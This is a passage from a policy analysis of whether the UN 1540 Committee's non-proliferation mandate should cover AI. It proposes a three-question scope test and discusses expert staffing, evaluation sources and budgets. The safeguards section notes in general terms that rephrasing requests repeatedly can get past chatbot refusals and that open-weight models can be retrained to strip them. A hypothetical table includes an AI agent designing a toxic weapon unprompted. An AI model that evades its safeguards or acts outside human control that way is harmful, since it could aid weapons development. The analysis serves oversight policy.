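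Other members have linked AI to the resolution directly. In March 2023 the United Arab Emirates' deputy ambassador, Abushahab, warned of AI misuse and said that the risk highlighted the importance of the "1540 non-proliferation architecture". A year later, the United Nations reported, Japan's representative listed AI and unmanned vehicles among the new challenges and urged the Committee and its experts to offer their knowledge to states more actively. Algeria connected AI with the same threat in 2025 and asked for a balance with peaceful uses. *Statement by H.E. Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, PR of Latvia to the United Nations* (2026), delivered to the Council in March 2026, describes proliferation risks as increasingly diffuse and mentions synthetic biology and cybersabotage.

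Supporters seem to outnumber opponents by a wide margin, but a single objection can stop a proposal in the Committee. Of the four governments that linked AI or related technology to the resolution, only Latvia will still be on the Council in 2027.

### A test for what belongs

The first words of the 2004 preamble, which the NPT Briefing Book's *United Nations Security Council* (2026) reprints, describe the threat as the proliferation of "nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as their means of delivery". A delegation can build a test from that phrase and the definition of a non-State actor:

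1. Does the case involve a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or a means of delivering one?
2. Is a non-State actor trying to make, get or use it?
3. Does an AI system help that actor to do so?

An AI subject belongs with the Committee only if all three answers are yes. Passing this test allows the Committee to discuss a subject but does not create a duty for states. For example, if extremists use an open-weight model to work on a nerve agent, the Committee may discuss the case, even though the 2004 text probably did not require any government to stop the model's publication.

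| Case | Weapon? | Non-State actor? | AI help? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | In |
| A militia flies a self-targeting drone with ordinary explosives | No | Yes | No | Out |
| A militia flies an AI-guided drone built to spray a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes | In |
| Criminals use an AI agent to break into a bank | No | Yes | No | Out |
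| Terrorists use an AI agent to steal a laboratory's notes on weaponising a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes | In |
| A government uses AI to improve its own warheads | Yes | No | No | Out |
| An AI agent designs a toxic weapon that nobody asked for | Yes | No | No | Out, though controls on suppliers still apply |

Some cyberattacks are harder to place inside or outside the mandate. Suppose terrorists use an AI agent to open the valves at a chlorine plant and poison the neighbourhood. Resolution 1540 doesn't define a chemical weapon, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition includes toxic chemicals intended for a prohibited purpose, so the mandate arguably covers this attack. The Committee could reasonably discuss how states protect stocks of toxic chemicals. It should leave the defence of industrial computer networks to others, because taking that on would extend its work to power stations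 and water supplies, and would make Russia's complaint about information security fair.

State weapons programmes usually fail the second question, but their suppliers may be private, as A.Q. Khan's network was. A company that secretly develops a weapon for a foreign government, using an AI system for part of the design, could be a non-State actor if it has no lawful authority for the work. If it only sells design software to a government's own scientists, the sale is a matter for export licensing. The Committee already deals with licensing under paragraph 3(d), whoever the buyer is, and the test shouldn't be used to narrow that work.

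An AI system acting outside human control fails the test unless a person or organisation is also trying to get the weapon. The Committee's tools are training, advice and reports on national laws, which would do little against such a system anyway. The Committee can still discuss checks by the companies that sell precursors or synthetic DNA.

AI that helps officials do existing work doesn't need to be tested against the mandate. UNODA's proposed tool for identifying controlled goods, for example, would be a way of carrying out paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540, much as a searchable database would be.

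### A proposal that fails the test

Nicolini's proposal shows how a reasonable concern can lead the Committee out of its mandate. She suggests either updating Resolution 1540 to include AI or adopting a separate resolution on emerging technologies. Both options would involve private companies, better monitoring and new definitions of threats. Her main argument is that armed groups can get AI-enabled drones, cyber tools and targeting software much more easily than nuclear or chemical weapons.

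That is probably true. Her case study is Libya, where a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces fighting for the internationally recognised government had used drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator. The drones carried conventional explosives, so the case fails the first question. It probably fails the second as well, because the forces were on the government's side. The panel also didn't establish that the drones had chosen their own targets.

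She argues that without reform Resolution 1540 could become increasingly irrelevant. Adding conventional drones would make it relevant to more conflicts, but would remove the limit that made it acceptable in 2004. Every government that buys or sells drones would have an interest in the new text, and talks on autonomous weapons have been under way in Geneva since 2014. Her second option, an independent resolution, suits her subject better.

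One example she mentions briefly, AI models that optimise the dispersal of a chemical or biological agent, would meet the test. A delegation could use that example without adopting the rest of the proposal. But if the delegation cites the whole paper in support of extending Resolution 1540, a sceptical member can point out that most of the paper concerns something else.

### Whether a new committee would avoid the scope dispute

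Members could not object that AI was outside the remit of a committee created to address it. They would instead argue over the committee's mandate while negotiating it, and Russia and the other permanent members could veto the result. Security Council Report (2026) describes the Council's engagement with these technologies as "limited, fragmented, and politically contested", so members would have little agreement to build on.

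The committee could then have a worse problem with mandate creep. The subject of AI doesn't set a clear limit on a committee's work, since governments and companies use AI in warfare, policing, medicine and elections. A new body would need a test like the one above in its founding text, and if that text confined it to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, it would do much the same work as the 1540 Committee. If members gave it a wider mandate, they could use each annual programme to fight about which uses of AI threaten peace.

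A new committee's one real advantage is that members could write its limits for AI from the start, without reopening the 2004 bargain behind Resolution 1540. It is the more honest choice for dangers that fail the first question of the test, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks.

### The Group of Experts

The Committee was still considering the Group of Experts' three vacancies in March 2026, according to Security Council Report. The Secretary-General had appointed a new coordinator, Luiz Carlos de Faria of Brazil, in January. A British official interviewed in UNODA's *1540er* (2026) mentioned vacancies in June. There is no public sign that the Committee has filled them since, so the latest firm count is six of nine posts filled.

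When the Council formalised the group in 2011, it asked for people with appropriate experience and mentioned broad geographic representation. Candidates therefore have to know the subject, come from a suitable country and avoid an objection from any of fifteen governments before the Secretary-General can appoint them. In March 2024, members were disputing six appointments at once. The United Nations reported that one delegate complained that repeated obstruction had blocked compromises that would have allowed all six without delay. The United Kingdom hoped that the new experts would bring fresh technical knowledge.

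The group's work requires knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, export and border controls, and the drafting of laws. The Council has never reserved a post for an AI expert. Some of the experts may still know about AI, and a specialist in export controls will certainly have dealt with software, but it would be luck if any of them had tested a large language model for weapons risks.

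The Committee's experts are also busy. Besides its outreach events, the Committee held four formal meetings in 2025 up to mid-November, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025). It received five new requests for assistance, and 20 states updated their contacts. During the reporting period, the Committee and its experts also visited four states to help with action plans. The experts supported most of this work while helping to prepare the first technical guide, and they must now prepare a comprehensive review.

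### What judging AI safeguards would require

Suppose a company tells its government that its chatbot refused 99% of dangerous requests in a test. A specialist in model evaluation would ask who wrote the requests, whether the testers disguised any of them, and how many attempts they made. If a customer can rephrase the same question a hundred times, a chatbot with a 1% failure rate may well answer it.

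Someone with a background in biosecurity or chemistry would then have to judge whether each answer that got through repeats a textbook or solves a problem that beginners usually can't. An AI specialist without laboratory experience could easily miss the difference, and so could a biologist who has never seen how a model's answer changes when the user asks again.

Reviewing cloud services requires different knowledge. A reviewer would want to know how long the company keeps its records, whether a banned customer can return with another email address, and who checks the customers of a reseller that offers the model under its own name. Most of these questions don't apply to an open-weight model. Its refusals also offer little protection because users can retrain the model to remove them. The reviewer would instead look at what the developer left out of the training data and how much work it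 would take to add it back.

Few people have all of these skills, so one AI post wouldn't equip the Committee to judge safeguards. It doesn't need to judge them, because its existing task is to examine what states have done. Testing companies' products would also come very close to the "control and oversight" that Russia rejects. The Committee needs one or two people who can tell whether a law covers the right services, explain technical advice to diplomats, and recognise when to ask someone else.

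### Where the expertise could come from

The easiest step is to fill a vacant post with a biosecurity specialist who has also helped to test AI models. That person would suit the present work and could cover AI as part of it. The Council has already approved nine posts, so this needs no resolution. A member that considers AI out of scope could still object to the candidate, so the candidate should be someone the Committee would want for their biology expertise alone. A tenth post would need a new Council decision, as the ninth did in 2012, and money from the General Assembly.

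A government could instead lend an official and keep paying the salary. The UN calls such people gratis personnel. In 1997 the General Assembly restricted their use, largely because developing countries feared that rich governments were buying influence in the Secretariat. The rules still allow governments to lend specialists for limited periods. But some governments with AI specialists to spare are home to the companies that build the models, so other members would watch a secondment closely.

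The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has a wider membership. Its 40 scientists serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without telling governments what to do. The Committee could use a chapter on weapons risks as common ground, particularly with countries that distrust American or British assessments. But the Assembly confined the panel to the non-military domain, and members may disagree over whether terrorist weapons fall within it. The panel also reports on its own timetable and doesn't test models for other UN bodies. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

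National AI security institutes have the most practical experience. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests advanced models with the cooperation of their developers and employs chemical and biological specialists. Its most useful results are often too sensitive to publish, and it would be very unlikely to share them with a committee that includes Russia and China. But it could explain its testing methods without revealing the results. Russia may reject advice from a single Western institute, so the Committee would do better to invite several, including one from Asia.

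The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a better partner for chemistry. It has 193 member states, its own scientists and a network of laboratories, and it set up a temporary working group on AI in 2025. It already works with UNODA. In March 2026, UNODA's Africa coordinator spoke at a training course on preventing illicit chemical transfers, held in Uganda in partnership with the OPCW. Russia has rejected some of the OPCW's findings on Syria, but a briefing on AI and chemistry need not discuss them. Biology has no equivalent organisation, since the Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support unit and no inspectors.

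UNODA's 1540 Support Unit is the closest source of help, although its strength is organising people. Its regional coordinators know national officials and can arrange workshops. The unit is also a partner in 1540 TechHorizon, which the University of Warwick convened in London on 18 September 2025. According to UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* (2025), the initiative brings together British university researchers, government officials and specialists in AI, export control and weapons risks. They want to explore how such people could help implement the resolution, both by using new technology and by guarding against it.

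TechHorizon seems so far to have produced more discussion than advice. At its June 2026 symposium, participants also discussed autonomous systems and services rented online, and contributors received comments on their proposals for a publication. UNODA doesn't report any model testing or formal advice to the Committee. The initiative is useful for finding specialists and working out what to ask them. Because TechHorizon's members are based in one country, the Committee would also need to look elsewhere, and could start with contributors to UNICRI's *Fourth issue of 1540 Compass*, which covers emerging technologies from AI to blockchain.

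The Committee could sensibly rely on one suitable appointee to the Group of Experts, OPCW briefings on chemistry, and occasional briefings on biology and model testing from institutes in different regions. That would help it understand national measures on AI without making it an authority on which models are safe.

### A staffing illustration

The calculation below estimates how long it would take to review a few AI fields for all 193 states. It is an illustration, with assumed hours, and not a UN estimate. The assumptions are:

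- The reviewers check three fields for each state: criminal laws on knowing help through AI, controls on sending models abroad, and information for developers.
- A full review takes 12 hours per state, of which nine go on finding and reading the laws, two on a second expert's check, and one on writing to the government.
- In a shorter version, 30 states with relevant companies or laws get the full 12 hours, while the other 163 get three hours each.
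- Each expert works 1,600 hours a year.
- The existing experts can spare 10% of their time.
- A new group of five could spend 60% of its time on reviews, and the rest on meetings, travel and drafting.
- The new group would need ten extra hours for every state, because it would start without matrices or contacts.

| Team | Hours available per year | Full review | Shorter review |
|---|---|---|---|
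| Six existing experts | 960 | 29 months | 11 months |
| Nine experts in the existing group | 1,440 | 19 months | 7 months |
| New group of five | 4,800 | 11 months | 7 months |

Filling the three vacancies would produce a full review about as quickly as creating the new group, if the Committee could agree on the candidates. The new group would have no other work to slow it down, but the first experts under Resolution 1540 took nine months to a year to start. With a similar delay, the new group would finish its review 20 to 23 months after the Council created it.

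Examining only some states closely saves more time than filling the vacancies. Six experts would finish this shorter review in 11 months, while nine would need 19 months for the full one. If the six started in January 2027 with the 30 most relevant states, they would have 640 hours before the comprehensive review's draft is due on 1 September. In that time, they could finish those 30 and look briefly at about 90 others. They would learn less about the states they reviewed briefly, but many of those have no AI developer and little law to read.

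The 10% figure is the most doubtful assumption. At 5%, six experts would need almost five years for a full review, and by then many of the first entries would be out of date. The hours also exclude translation and the time the Committee takes to approve the results. More importantly, they cover only reading laws, and the Committee could not learn from more reading whether a company's safeguards actually stop anyone.

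### Budget limits

Money is short for every option. In December 2025 the General Assembly approved a regular UN budget of about $3.45 billion for 2026, roughly 7% less than the year before, and cut some 2,900 posts. A month later the Secretary-General warned that unpaid contributions could cause the organisation's financial collapse. The Group of Experts depends on the regular budget, so even a post the Council has authorised may stay empty while the UN saves cash.

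Voluntary funds are no easier to find. In March 2026 the Support Unit met other UN bodies and regional coordinators to discuss sharing costs. According to UNODA, participants described an "increasingly constrained and competitive funding environment" and noted that donors want measurable results. The unit has been looking for money for a project for small island states, the AI tool, and even the continued work of its Asia-Pacific coordinator. A donor that pays for AI training may be diverting money from one of these.

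A new committee would have to ask the General Assembly for five additional salaries and support staff during these cuts. It could recruit AI specialists from the outset, which the 1540 Committee can't easily do. But those specialists would soon need colleagues who understand pathogens, nerve agents and export licences, and the 1540 Committee has struggled for years to fill such posts.
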